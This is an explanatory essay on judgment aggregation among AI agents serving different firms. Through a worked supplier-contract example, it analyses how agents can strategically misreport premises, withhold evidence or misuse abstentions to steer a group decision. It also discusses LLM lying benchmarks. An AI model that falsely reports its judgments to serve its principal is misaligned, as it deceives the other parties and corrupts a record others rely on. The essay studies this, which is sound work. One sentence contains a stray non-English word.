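# Strategic misreporting of judgments by AI agents serving different principals

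## How a group of agents combines judgments on connected questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no judgments on several connected questions into judgments of its own. Questions are connected when the answers to some of them settle the answers to others. For example, a court may have to hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Its answers about the contract and the breach then settle its answer about liability. Lawyers, philosophers and economists built the theory with courts and committees in mind, but it doesn't require the members to be people. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) includes combining several AI agents' inputs among the problems the theory covers.

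Three firms are considering a joint contract with a supplier, which either all three sign or none does. Each firm sends an AI agent, a program that can read documents, weigh them and act on the firm's behalf, and the three agents have to decide together. They consider three propositions: *a*, that the supplier's security is adequate; *b*, that it can deliver on time; and *c*, that the firms should sign. The firms have agreed in advance that *c* holds if and only if *a* and *b* both hold. Propositions *a* and *b* are called the premises, *c* is the conclusion, and the agreed link is the connection rule, which logicians write *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), with ↔ for "if and only if" and ∧ for "and".

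The agents have read the same audit reports and shipping records but reached different views. Agent 1 trusts both the security and the delivery dates, so it favours signing. Agent 2 trusts the security but not the delivery dates, so it opposes signing. Agent 3 trusts the delivery dates but not the security, so it also opposes signing.

Each firm is its agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A single company running three copies of a model to assess a supplier would want only each copy's best guess at the truth. Three separate firms may want different things from the contract. One may be short of parts, for example, while another has a cheaper source lined up. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) distinguishes preferences from judgments with an example about food. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong or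 has a reason to reconsider. If one believes that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is mistaken, and the disagreement should make both reconsider. The agents are there to supply judgments about security and delivery, but their principals also have preferences about the contract.

AI agents are starting to vote on behalf of separate principals, mostly as proxies. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, by a political scientist who built one for personal use, reports that JPMorgan is replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote $7 trillion in client assets, and that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for DAOs (online organisations that members govern by vote). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) speculates about a legislature of millions of such proxies.

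### The supplier case in formal terms

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) uses the example of a university committee deciding on tenure. Its three members have exactly this pattern of views, but about teaching and research instead of security and delivery. The paper's definitions apply to the supplier case without change.

| | *a*: security adequate | *b*: delivery on time | *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*) | *c*: sign |
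|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. Here it has eight members: *a*, *b*, *c*, the connection rule, and the negation of each, where ¬*a* means "not *a*". The agenda includes the rule because an agent could dispute it, for example by holding that price also matters, though all three agents here accept it.

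A *judgment set* consists of all the propositions on the agenda that an agent, or the group, accepts. Agent 2's judgment set is {*a*, ¬*b*, *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), ¬*c*}. It is complete because it contains one member of every pair of a proposition and its negation, and consistent because its members can all be true together. List and Pettit (2002) state in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that judgments in their sense do not come in degrees, so an agent that accepts *b* hesitantly and one that accepts it without hesitation are both recorded simply as accepting it.

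A *profile* is the list of judgment sets, one for each agent, here the three rows of the table (A₁, A₂, A₃). An *aggregation rule* is a function F that takes a profile and returns a collective judgment set, A = F(A₁, A₂, A₃). This definition includes a dictatorship of agent 1, which returns A₁ whatever the other two agents think. Much of the theory adds the condition of universal domain, which requires the rule to return a collective judgment set for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets. If all three agents accept the connection rule, each agent's judgments on *a* and *b* determine its judgment on *c*, so each agent has four possible judgment sets and there are 4³ = 64 profiles.

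### Three ways to vote

The obvious procedure is *propositionwise majority voting*, which takes a separate majority vote on every proposition, including the conclusion. Agents 1 and 2 accept *a*, agents 1 and 3 accept *b*, all three accept the connection rule, and agents 2 and 3 reject *c*. The collective judgment set is therefore {*a*, *b*, *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), ¬*c*}, which is inconsistent. The group holds that the supplier is secure and punctual, that the firms should sign if and only if it is both, and that they should not sign, although no individual agent holds this combination of judgments. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

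Two other procedures avoid the contradiction. Under *premise-based voting*, the agents vote only on *a* and *b*, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. Both premises pass, so the firms sign. Under *conclusion-based voting*, the agents vote only on *c*, and the group forms no judgment on the premises. The motion to sign fails by two votes to one.

| Voting rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | Collective judgment set |
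|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositionwise majority | Yes | Yes | No | Complete but inconsistent |
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete and consistent |
| Conclusion-based | None | None | No | Consistent but incomplete |

So the firms sign under one sensible procedure and decline to under another, even though the agents' views are the same. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write in *The Many as One* that when courts face such cases, the choice of voting protocol determines who wins.

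List and Pettit trace the problem to the fact that a different majority supports each premise. Only the agents who belong to both majorities have grounds for accepting the conclusion, and they are a minority, in this case agent 1 alone. With more premises, there may be no such agent. List and Pettit give the example of three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts only one of these premises, and each doubts a different one. Every premise therefore passes by two to one, and premise-based voting commits the group to giving up the pay rise, which all three workers oppose.

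In the supplier case, the contradiction occurs in 6 of the 64 profiles, and those 6 differ only in which agent holds which set of judgments. This count doesn't estimate how often real agents would reach the contradiction, because the profiles are not equally likely. Agents that run on the same underlying model and read the same files would presumably agree more often than they would by chance.

The same problem arises when either of two findings is enough for a conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article describes a criminal appeal in which either a coerced confession or an improperly selected jury would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge finds the first fault, another finds the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three would therefore reverse, but if the court votes on each fault separately, both grounds fail by two to one and the conviction stands. The problem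 also arises when agents report numbers instead of yes or no. In Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the median estimates do not. The medians are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, while the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averages have the same problem.

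### What each procedure gives up

List and Pettit describe the choice as one between two demands. *Individual responsiveness* means that the group's view on each question follows its members' votes on that question, and *collective rationality* means that the group's views are consistent with one another. Propositionwise majority voting is fully responsive but sometimes produces inconsistent views. Premise-based voting ensures consistency by overriding the majority of two agents who are against signing. A less familiar way to restore consistency is to keep the vote against signing and override the majority on one of the premises. In the supplier case, the group would record that the supplier is insecure, or that it is late, against the votes of two of the three agents. Because the vote was two to one on each premise, it gives no ground for choosing which premise to override.

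Premise-based voting appeals to people who think a group should be able to give reasons. Its advocates, most prominently Philip Pettit, start from deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions should rest on reasons the group has settled together. List and Pettit point out that this applies to many bodies, including committees that award contracts under set criteria, and that past judgments still matter after the meeting. A party that promised lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June has little room left when it sets the rest of its budget in September. Past judgments would matter for the three firms too. Premise-based voting leaves them with a *collective record*, the judgments on premises and conclusion that the group adopts and that others may later rely on. An insurer or an auditor could learn from it that the group found the supplier's security adequate.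 A conclusion-based vote would record only the refusal to sign, without a reason.

Conclusion-based voting gives a group no collective reasons for its decision, which is an advantage for some groups. Dietrich and List connect this kind of voting with a minimal liberal idea, that a group should decide only on practical outcomes and leave each member's reasons private. Firms that compete elsewhere might well want to keep their reasons private.

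Kornhauser and Sager (1993) do not recommend one procedure for all cases. In *The One and the Many*, they propose a "metavote", in which the judges discuss what is at stake (for instance, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, and whether the issues are independent) and then vote on which procedure to use. For the three firms, the timing of the metavote would matter, because if the agents already know one another's views, they can choose the outcome by choosing the procedure.

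### Where the problem came from

The Marquis de Condorcet described an early version of this problem in 1785, when he showed that majorities can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* even if every voter's own ranking is consistent. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, points out that Condorcet treated a ranking as a set of propositions that the voter accepts or rejects, and described the majority's choices as an inconsistent系统, which is close to the modern view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* records that problems with the same structure as the supplier case appeared in the work of Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Neither work led to a body of research on the subject.

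The current interest in judgment aggregation began in American legal scholarship. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, like most of the field, trace it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article. Mongin objects that the *doctrinal paradox* first appears in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone, and that the standard breach-of-contract example dates from 1993. He is right about the definition, though the criminal appeal in the 1986 article has the same structure, and Kornhauser and Sager already called the result paradoxical. Pettit gave the problem its broader name, the discursive dilemma, in 2001. A year later, he and List formalized it in logic and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting.

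Mongin argues that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. In the doctrinal paradox, a court reaches one verdict if it votes issue by issue and another if it votes on the case as a whole. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single collective judgment set, and one can state it without marking any proposition as a premise or a conclusion. To formulate the dilemma, List and Pettit had to treat the legal doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to vote on. Mongin doubts that a doctrine is a proposition, since it may be closer to a command. The supplier case gives his doubt some support, because the firms fixed the connection rule before the meeting and it is not obvious that their agents are entitled to vote on it. Premise-based voting, as Dietrich and List define it, takes the connection rule as given, so the agents do not vote on it.

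Kornhauser and Sager assumed that the judges on a court vote sincerely. They granted that strategic voting may well occur on real courts, but they called it at odds with the idea of aggregating judgments and left it out of their analysis. More than twenty years later, Dietrich and List wrote that the question of which aggregation rules are vulnerable to strategic voting had still received little attention. They thought the question was pressing because a member's judgments are typically private information. In the supplier case, the other two agents see agent 2's answer about delivery but can't directly check whether it matches what agent 2 believes.

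## What counts as a strategic misreport

Suppose the three firms choose premise-based voting. If every agent reports what it believes, the firms sign. Agents 2 and 3 think this is the wrong decision, and either of them can prevent it alone.

Agent 3 trusts the delivery dates but not the security. Its vote against *a* changes nothing, because agents 1 and 2 both accept *a*, but they are split on *b*, so agent 3 has the deciding vote there. If it votes yes, in line with its belief, *b* passes and the firms sign, but if it votes no, *b* fails and the connection rule commits the group to rejecting *c*. Agent 2 can block the contract in the same way by misreporting its judgment on *a*. It believes that the security is adequate, but if it denies this, *a* fails and so does the contract.

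| Reports | *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Sign |
| Agent 3 falsely rejects *b* | Yes, 2–1 | No, 1–2 | Don't sign |
| Agent 2 falsely rejects *a* | No, 1–2 | Yes, 2–1 | Don't sign |
| Both misreport | No, 1–2 | No, 1–2 | Don't sign |

Agent 3's false report, {¬*a*, ¬*b*, *c* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), ¬*c*}, is complete and consistent, and an honest agent that distrusted the supplier on both counts would submit the same one. It is even truthful about *c*, the proposition that agent 3 wants to influence. Dietrich and List work through the same misreport in their tenure example. They add that if agents 2 and 3 care only about the conclusion, rejecting both premises never gives them a worse result than sincere voting and sometimes gives them a better one.

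### The definition of manipulability

The 2007 definition by Dietrich and List compares what happens when one agent changes its report and all the others keep theirs. Two judgment sets agree on a proposition *p* if both contain it or neither does. An aggregation rule F is *manipulable* at the profile (A₁, …, Aₙ) by agent *i* on proposition *p* if

- Aᵢ disagrees with F(A₁, …, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ) on *p*, and
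- Aᵢ agrees with F(A₁, …, Aᵢ*, …, Aₙ) on *p*, for some other judgment set Aᵢ* that the agent could submit.

Here Aᵢ is the agent's sincere judgment set, which both lines of the definition use. The group's new judgment has to match what the agent really thinks about *p*, not what it reported. Dietrich and List had human committees in mind, but the definition refers only to judgment sets and reports, so it also applies to AI agents.

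In the supplier case, agent 3 can manipulate the result on *c* under premise-based voting. It can't manipulate the result on *a*, although it disagrees with the group about that too, because it already votes against *a* and has only one vote.

The definition counts a gain on one proposition and ignores losses on the others. Before the misreport, agent 3 agrees with the group about delivery but not about security or the contract. Afterwards, it agrees about the contract but not about security or delivery. Dokow and Falik (2018) point out in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* that manipulation has no canonical definition in judgment aggregation. They call a misreport a *partial* manipulation if it wins the group's agreement on at least one issue, a *full* manipulation if it does so without losing agreement on any other, and a *Hamming* manipulation if it increases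 the number of issues on which the group agrees with the agent. Agent 3 wins one issue and loses one, so its manipulation is only partial. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) uses the Hamming measure, by which neither agent 2 nor agent 3 could manipulate the vote. That answer would be right for an agent that cared equally about every proposition, but it is strange for a firm that stands to gain or lose from the contract and has no other interest in the delivery question.

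In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the definition to numerical reports, where a misreport need only move the group's figure towards the agent's own. Suppose three agents estimate a delivery delay at 10, 12 and 20 days, and the group takes the average, 14. The agent that estimates 20 days can raise the average to 20 by reporting 38.

Manipulability in this sense is an *opportunity*, which depends on the rule and not on anyone's motives. Under conclusion-based voting, the same three agents with the same views have no such opportunity on *c*, because agents 2 and 3 get the result they favour by voting sincerely and agent 1 is outvoted whatever it reports. An *incentive* to manipulate depends on what the agent cares about. Agent 3 has one if it cares only about whether the firms sign, but not if it cares most about a correct finding on delivery. Dietrich and List (2026) add that whether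 an agent acts on an opportunity also depends on how much it knows about the others' judgments and whether it cares about being truthful. The three firms could therefore find every opportunity by studying their voting rule, but to find the incentives they would have to know something about the agents and the instructions each one carries.

### Counting the opportunities

The 64 profiles of the supplier case are few enough to check them all. Premise-based voting leads to signing in 16 of them.

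| Sincere judgments | Profiles | Result of sincere voting | Can an agent that rejects *c* reverse it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept both premises | 1 | Sign | No agent rejects *c* |
| Exactly two accept both premises | 9 | Sign | No |
| One accepts both, one only *a*, one only *b* | 6 | Sign | Yes, either of the two |
| All other profiles | 48 | Don't sign | Nothing to reverse |

In the nine profiles where two agents accept both premises, they form a majority for each premise whatever the third agent reports. In the six discursive dilemma profiles, only one agent accepts both premises. Each premise then passes only with the vote of an agent that rejects the conclusion, and that agent can defeat the premise by voting no. An agent that accepts *c* never has an opportunity on *c*, because it already votes yes on both premises.

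The link between the dilemma and manipulation holds for any odd number of agents, provided the agents that reject *c* can act together. Let *n* be the number of agents and *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 the number of votes needed for a majority. Let *x* be the number of agents that accept both premises, *y* the number that accept only *a*, and *z* the number that accept only *b*. Suppose sincere premise-based voting accepts *c*, which means that *x* + *y* ≥ *m* and *x* + *z* ≥ *m*. The profile is then a dilemma exactly when a majority rejects *c*, that is, when *x* < *m*. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) states the same condition with *n*/2 in place of *m*.

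If the profile is a dilemma and every agent that rejects *c* votes against *a*, only the *x* agents that accept both premises vote for *a*. Since *x* < *m*, *a* fails, and *c* fails with it. If the profile isn't a dilemma, then *x* ≥ *m*, so the *x* agents that accept both premises are enough to pass each premise, and *c* stands whatever the other agents report. The agents that reject *c* can therefore overturn it exactly when the profile is a dilemma. The same argument works for more than two premises, where *x* is the number of agents that accept them all and the agents that reject *c* can pick any one premise to vote down.

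Agents that sincerely reject the conclusion can therefore overturn it only when they are a majority. Their misreports then produce the same result as a direct vote on *c* would have, but also put a false finding about the supplier into the collective record.

One agent may not be able to change the result, however. Suppose that, of seven agents, three accept both premises, two accept only *a* and two accept only *b*. Each premise passes by five votes to two, but only three agents support *c*, so the profile is a dilemma. If one agent that accepts only *a* falsely rejects it, *a* still passes by four to three. Two misreports are enough if both agents reject the same premise. If one agent falsely rejects *a* and another falsely rejects *b*, both premises pass by four to three and the firms still sign. By the definition above, no single agent can manipulate premise-based voting on *c* at this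 profile, though a coalition of two can.

Seven is the smallest odd number of agents that can face a dilemma in which no single agent can bring down a premise, and even then such dilemmas are unusual. Of the 16,384 possible profiles for seven agents, 2,940 are dilemmas. In 2,730 of these, at least one premise passes by a single vote and one agent can bring it down. The other 210 all have the 3–2–2 pattern.

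How often real groups would face such profiles depends heavily on the assumptions. If all four judgment sets are equally likely and the agents judge independently, List calculates that the chance of a dilemma is 9.4% with three agents (6 in 64), 21.6% with eleven, and close to 25% in large groups. If each agent instead has a 33% chance of holding each of the three judgment sets that make up the dilemma, the chance rises to 21.6% with three agents and 61.9% with eleven. If each agent has a 55% chance of accepting both premises, a 20% chance of accepting only *a*, and a 20% chance of accepting only *b*, the chance of a dilemma is 13.2% with three agents but below 0.1% with a thousand.

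Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, note that researchers have widely criticised the assumption of equal likelihood as unrealistic. Their model lets the agents' underlying leanings be correlated in any way and adds independent noise to each. As the group grows, the chance of a dilemma is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or doesn't shrink, depending on the leanings and the voting rule. Nobody can tell which case applies to the firms' agents without knowing how they tend to judge suppliers.

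### Conduct that resembles a misreport

A strategic misreport is a report that differs from the agent's sincere judgment and that the agent makes in order to change the collective result. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) describes manipulation in much the same way, as reporting a judgment that differs from one's beliefs to influence the outcome in one's favour. Other conduct can produce the same votes, and some of it is hard to distinguish from strategic misreporting even with full access to the agent.

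An agent that misreads a shipping record and wrongly rejects *b* makes an error, not a strategic misreport. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. To find a language model's beliefs, they ask it about the same proposition three times without any pressure to lie. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly separates lying from hallucination. It counts a false answer as a lie if the model knows the true one and has an incentive to give another, even when nobody told it to lie. For example, a prompt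 may cast the model as a salesperson who must do whatever it takes to sell.

Error and misreport are hard to tell apart when an agent's instructions affect what it believes. Suppose agent 3 accepts *b* when someone asks it neutrally. After reading instructions that make clear its firm doesn't want the contract, it weighs the same records differently and rejects *b*. By the test that Ren and colleagues use, agent 3 is lying, because the test takes an agent's belief to be the answer it gives without pressure. But the instructions may have changed its assessment, in which case it is reporting its current belief and is biased rather than dishonest. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that might change a model's beliefs. Firms can't do the same, because an agent needs instructions to act for them. Sometimes the question of whether an agent is misreporting may have no answer.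 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

Agents can disagree sincerely even when neither is mistaken about the records. Agents 1 and 3 may agree on every fact about the supplier's security and still differ on whether it is "adequate", because agent 3 applies a stricter standard. Agent 3's vote is sincere if it applies that standard to every supplier, but it is misreporting if it adopts the standard only after working out how the vote will go, even if each sentence in its explanation is true. One check would be to give a copy of agent 3 the same file and a principal that wants the contract, and see whether its standard changes. If it does, the comparison still can't show whether the agent chose its standard strategically or its judgment was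 biased.

An agent that has no view can honestly abstain. Terzopoulou (2020), in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, assumes that an abstention means the agent has no view, but shows that its effect depends on how the rule counts it. Procedural decisions in the UN Security Council need nine votes in favour out of fifteen, so an abstention works like a no. In the Council of the European Union, an abstention on a matter that requires unanimity works like a yes. If the three firms require two yes votes for each premise, agent 3 can block the contract by leaving *b* blank, without saying anything false about delivery. This is a misreport if the firms have agreed that a blank means "no opinion", because agent 3 has one. If they have agreed that it means only "no vote", agent 3 has declined to share a judgment, as it may be entitled to do.

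An agent can also leave one judgment blank to give its other judgment more weight. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, studies a rule that gives more weight to agents that judge only one premise, on the assumption that they judge it more accurately. Under such a rule, an agent that has studied both premises can appear to have studied only one by leaving the other blank.

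An agent can also influence the result before anyone votes. Suppose agent 3 withholds a shipping record showing that the supplier is punctual. The others may then reject *b* in good faith. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) treats choosing which arguments to reveal as a different problem from voting on arguments that everyone can see. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts hiding information as deception, along with false claims and statements that invite a wrong belief. But withholding the record isn't a misreport as long as the agent votes as it believes. The firms could ask each agent to confirm that it has shared every relevant record. An agent that withheld one and answered yes would then be making a false report, though about disclosure rather than the supplier.

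Agents may also misreport in order to conform. Terzopoulou and Endriss distinguish agents that want the group's judgment to match their own from agents that want their own report to match the group's. If agent 2 believes *b* is false but votes for it to avoid standing out, knowing that the other two accept it, the result doesn't change. But conformity can change results when agents vote in turn. Suppose agent 1 accepts *b*, agent 2 privately rejects it but follows agent 1, and agent 3 rejects it. The premise passes only because agent 2 conformed. Agent 2's report is false and decisive, but it isn't strategic, because agent 2 wasn't trying to get *b* accepted. Changing agent 1's vote would distinguish the two motives, since a conformist would follow the change and an agent trying to get *b* accepted would still vote for it.

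Finally, a principal's preference is not a judgment about the supplier. A firm that pretends to be reluctant so that the supplier will cut its price misstates what it wants, but it says nothing false about security or delivery. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who accepts that CO₂ emissions cause global warming but doesn't want the group to accept it, because the group would then raise taxes on emissions. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) also separates judgment from preference in a test of language models. The model knows the true state and advises someone who wants to act on it, while the model's own payoff favours a higher action by a fixed amount. A false message about the state therefore can't be mistaken for a statement of preference.

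The word "should" in the supplier case makes it harder to tell a misreport from a truthful answer. Suppose agent 1 accepts both premises, but its principal has found a cheaper source. When asked only whether the firms should sign, it answers no. That answer contradicts what it believes under the agreed connection rule, but is true if agent 1 takes the question to be whether its own firm wants the contract. Premise-based voting removes the ambiguity, because agent 1 has to say something false about security or delivery to vote against the contract.

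Such a misreport can also occur outside the six profiles counted above. Suppose agents 1 and 2 accept both premises and agent 3 rejects both. This profile isn't a dilemma. Agent 3 can't stop the contract, but agent 1 can by falsely rejecting *a*, which leaves agent 2 as the only vote for *a*. Yet premise-based voting isn't manipulable by agent 1 on *c* in Dietrich and List's sense, because agent 1's sincere judgment already agreed with the group's. Their definition covers agents that move the group towards their own judgment, whereas agent 1 moves the group away from its own judgment and towards what its principal wants.

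## What a loyal agent wants the group to conclude

The definition of manipulability leaves out what agents want, so working out who gains from a misreport also requires their preferences. Dietrich and List give each agent a ranking of the judgment sets the group might adopt, and ask which rankings are compatible with what the agent believes. A rule is strategy-proof for a class of preferences if no agent with a ranking in that class ever gains by misreporting. Fewer rules are strategy-proof for wider classes.

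### Four classes of preference

Let Aᵢ be agent *i*'s judgment set, and let B and B* be two judgment sets that the group might adopt. B is *at least as close* to Aᵢ as B* is if B agrees with Aᵢ on every proposition on which B* does. Agent *i* has *closeness-respecting* preferences if it ranks B at least as high as B* whenever B is at least as close to Aᵢ.

This leaves many pairs of results unranked. If agent 3 misreports its judgment on *b*, the group comes to agree with it about the contract but no longer agrees with it about delivery. Neither this result nor the result of reporting truthfully is at least as close to agent 3's judgments as the other, so agent 3 can prefer either one and still respect closeness.

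Most later work makes such comparisons by counting the issues on which two judgment sets differ. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) describes this count, called the Hamming distance, as the most common basis for preferences in the field. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* lets some issues weigh more than others. With weights, agent 3 gains from its misreport exactly when *c* weighs more than *b*.

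Two special cases of preferences that respect closeness matter most here. A *reason-oriented* agent cares only whether the group agrees with it on the premises, and an *outcome-oriented* agent cares only whether the group agrees on the conclusion. *Unrestricted* preferences need not be connected to what the agent believes.

Unlike a person at a meeting, a loyal AI agent takes its preferences from its principal, so its class depends on the principal's instructions. The instructions in this table extend Dietrich and List's theory to such agents and are not part of their paper.

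| Preferences | What the agent wants | An instruction that would produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness-respecting | Agreement with its own judgments on all propositions | "Assess the supplier and bring the others round to your assessment." |
| Reason-oriented | Agreement with its own judgments on *a* and *b* | "Get the findings on security and delivery right. We can live with either decision." |
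| Outcome-oriented | Agreement with its own judgment on *c* | "Get the decision right. We don't mind what reasons the group gives." |
| Unrestricted | Possibly anything | "We don't want this contract, whatever you find." |

In the first three rows, the agent wants the group to share its view of something. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* makes a similar assumption, that an agent's own judgment set is the result it likes best, and calls this assumption reasonable. It usually is for a member of a tenure committee, since someone who thinks a candidate teaches badly tends to want the committee to think so too. For an agent acting for a firm, the assumption holds only if the firm has in effect told the agent to find out the truth and get the group to accept it.

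### When sincere voting is the best an agent can do

Dietrich and List prove that, for closeness-respecting preferences, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when no agent can manipulate it. The argument is short.

Suppose first that no agent can manipulate the rule. If agent *i* would agree with the group on a proposition *p* after some misreport, it must already agree with the group on *p* when it votes sincerely, because otherwise it could manipulate the rule on *p*. The sincere result is therefore at least as close to the agent's judgments as the result of any misreport, so an agent that respects closeness can't prefer to misreport.

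Now suppose that agent *i* can manipulate the rule on *p*. The agent could care only about whether the group agrees with it about *p*. That preference respects closeness, and an agent with it gains by misreporting, so the rule isn't strategy-proof. The definition of manipulability can ignore losses on other propositions because some closeness-respecting agent cares about none of them.

The same reasoning applies to the premises alone, so premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented agents. A vote on *a* affects only the group's judgment on *a*, and a yes can only help *a* to pass. An agent that wants the group to share its view of *a* therefore does best to vote as it believes, and likewise for *b*. If a reason-oriented agent 3 denied that the supplier is punctual, it would lose the group's agreement about delivery and gain nothing on security, where the others outvote it. So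 it votes sincerely, even though the firms then sign a contract that it thinks they should refuse.

Conclusion-based voting passes the test for all three kinds of agent. The group adopts no judgment on the premises, so an agent can't change one by misreporting, and an agent can do no more to get its view on *c* accepted than vote sincerely. Dietrich and List accordingly find conclusion-based voting less vulnerable to manipulation than premise-based voting. However, it doesn't help a group that wants its reasons on record, because it is safe from manipulation partly because it doesn't collect them.

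### Why the two procedures lead to the same decision

Premise-based voting isn't strategy-proof for outcome-oriented agents, as the example of agents 2 and 3 illustrates. Dietrich and List show that, for a group of such agents, premise-based and conclusion-based voting are *strategically equivalent*, meaning that they produce the same judgment on the conclusion once every agent votes in its own best interest.

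The proof relies on the fact that, under premise-based voting, each outcome-oriented agent has a report that is at least as good for it as any other, whatever the rest of the group does. An agent that accepts *c* should vote yes on both premises, which is also its sincere report, and an agent that rejects *c* should vote no on both. A no vote never helps a premise pass, and *c* needs both premises, so no other report is better at stopping *c*.

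In the supplier case, agent 1 votes for both premises and agents 2 and 3 vote against both. Each premise fails by two votes to one and the firms don't sign, the same result as a direct vote on *c*. The two methods agree in any group with an odd number of agents, because those that accept *c* vote yes on every premise and the others vote no on every premise, so each premise passes if and only if a majority accepts *c*. Three outcome-oriented agents sign in 10 of the 64 profiles instead of 16, and the six profiles in which they no longer sign are the discursive dilemmas.

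Opponents who vote no on everything also don't have to agree beforehand on which premise to reject. In the group of seven described earlier, two of the contract's opponents had to choose the same premise to defeat the contract. If all four opponents reject both premises, each premise gets only three votes out of seven and fails.

The theorem depends on the definition of equilibrium. Dietrich and List consider reports that are best for an agent whatever the others do. A weaker definition requires only that no agent can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. Under that definition, it is an equilibrium for all three agents to vote yes on both premises, even though agents 2 and 3 oppose the contract, because no agent can change the outcome alone. Three yes votes on *c* are an equilibrium under conclusion-based voting for the same reason. Agents 2 and 3 have no reason to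 vote yes in these ways if they can work out their best reports.

The equivalence covers only the decision. Premise-based voting also puts two findings on the collective record, that the supplier is insecure and that it is late, and two of the three agents believe each finding is false.

### The oil company's owner

The oil company's owner believes that emissions cause global warming but wants the group to reject this premise, so the owner fits none of the first three classes. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof for people who want the group to adopt their own view of the premises. It does not stop someone like the owner, who wants the group to adopt the opposite view, from voting no.

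A human committee might treat such a member as an exception and ask them to withdraw. Among AI agents that serve different principals, the owner's position is much closer to normal, because the agent judges while its principal has the interests, and the agent's judgment may not favor the conclusion that serves those interests.

In the supplier case, suppose agent 2 reads more shipping records and changes its mind about delivery. It now accepts *a*, *b* and therefore *c*, but its firm owns a share in a rival supplier and profits if the three firms don't sign. Agents 1 and 3 haven't changed their minds.

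| Agent 2's report | *a* | *b* | Premise-based result | Vote on *c* | Conclusion-based result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 3–0 | Sign | Yes, 2–1 | Sign |
| No on everything | No, 1–2 | Yes, 2–1 | Don't sign | No, 1–2 | Don't sign |

Agent 2 blocks the contract under both rules. A single false vote changes the outcome even under conclusion-based voting, which was safe in all the earlier cases. Like agent 1's earlier misreport, this doesn't count as manipulation in Dietrich and List's sense.

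Counting profiles shows how much the earlier results depended on the assumption that an agent wants its own judgment to win. The first column counts the profiles at which some agent that disagrees with the sincere decision on *c* can reverse it alone. The second counts the profiles at which some agent, whatever it believes, could reverse the decision alone if its principal wanted that.

| Rule | Agents want their own judgment on *c* to prevail | Principals may want either result |
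|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 6 of 64 | 48 of 64 |
| Conclusion-based | 0 of 64 | 36 of 64 |

At 33 of the 48 profiles, a single agent could get a contract approved that sincere voting would reject. An agent whose firm is short of parts may be just as willing to vouch for a bad supplier as agent 2 is to disparage a good one.

The equivalence theorem carries over to these agents, although Dietrich and List don't apply it to them. Suppose each agent cares only about whether its principal gets the decision it wants. Under premise-based voting, an agent does best to vote yes on both premises if its principal wants the contract, and no on both otherwise. Under conclusion-based voting, it does best to vote for the decision its principal wants. Both rules therefore produce whatever a majority of the principals want. If all three agents think the supplier is secure and punctual, but two of the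 firms don't want the contract, the firms don't sign, and premise-based voting records two findings that no agent believes. The audit reports influence the decision only through whatever effect they had on the firms' wishes beforehand.

### No rule withstands every principal

Perhaps a cleverer rule would do better. If preferences are unrestricted, none does, apart from rules that ignore every report.

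Suppose that under some aggregation rule, there is a profile at which agent *i* can change the collective judgment set from B to B* by replacing its sincere report with another. With unrestricted preferences, agent *i* may prefer B* to B whatever it believes, and then it gains by misreporting. So if the rule is strategy-proof, no agent can ever change the result alone. But changing one agent's report at a time can turn any profile into any other, in at most three steps in the supplier case. Since none of these steps changes the result, the rule returns the same judgment set at all 64 profiles.

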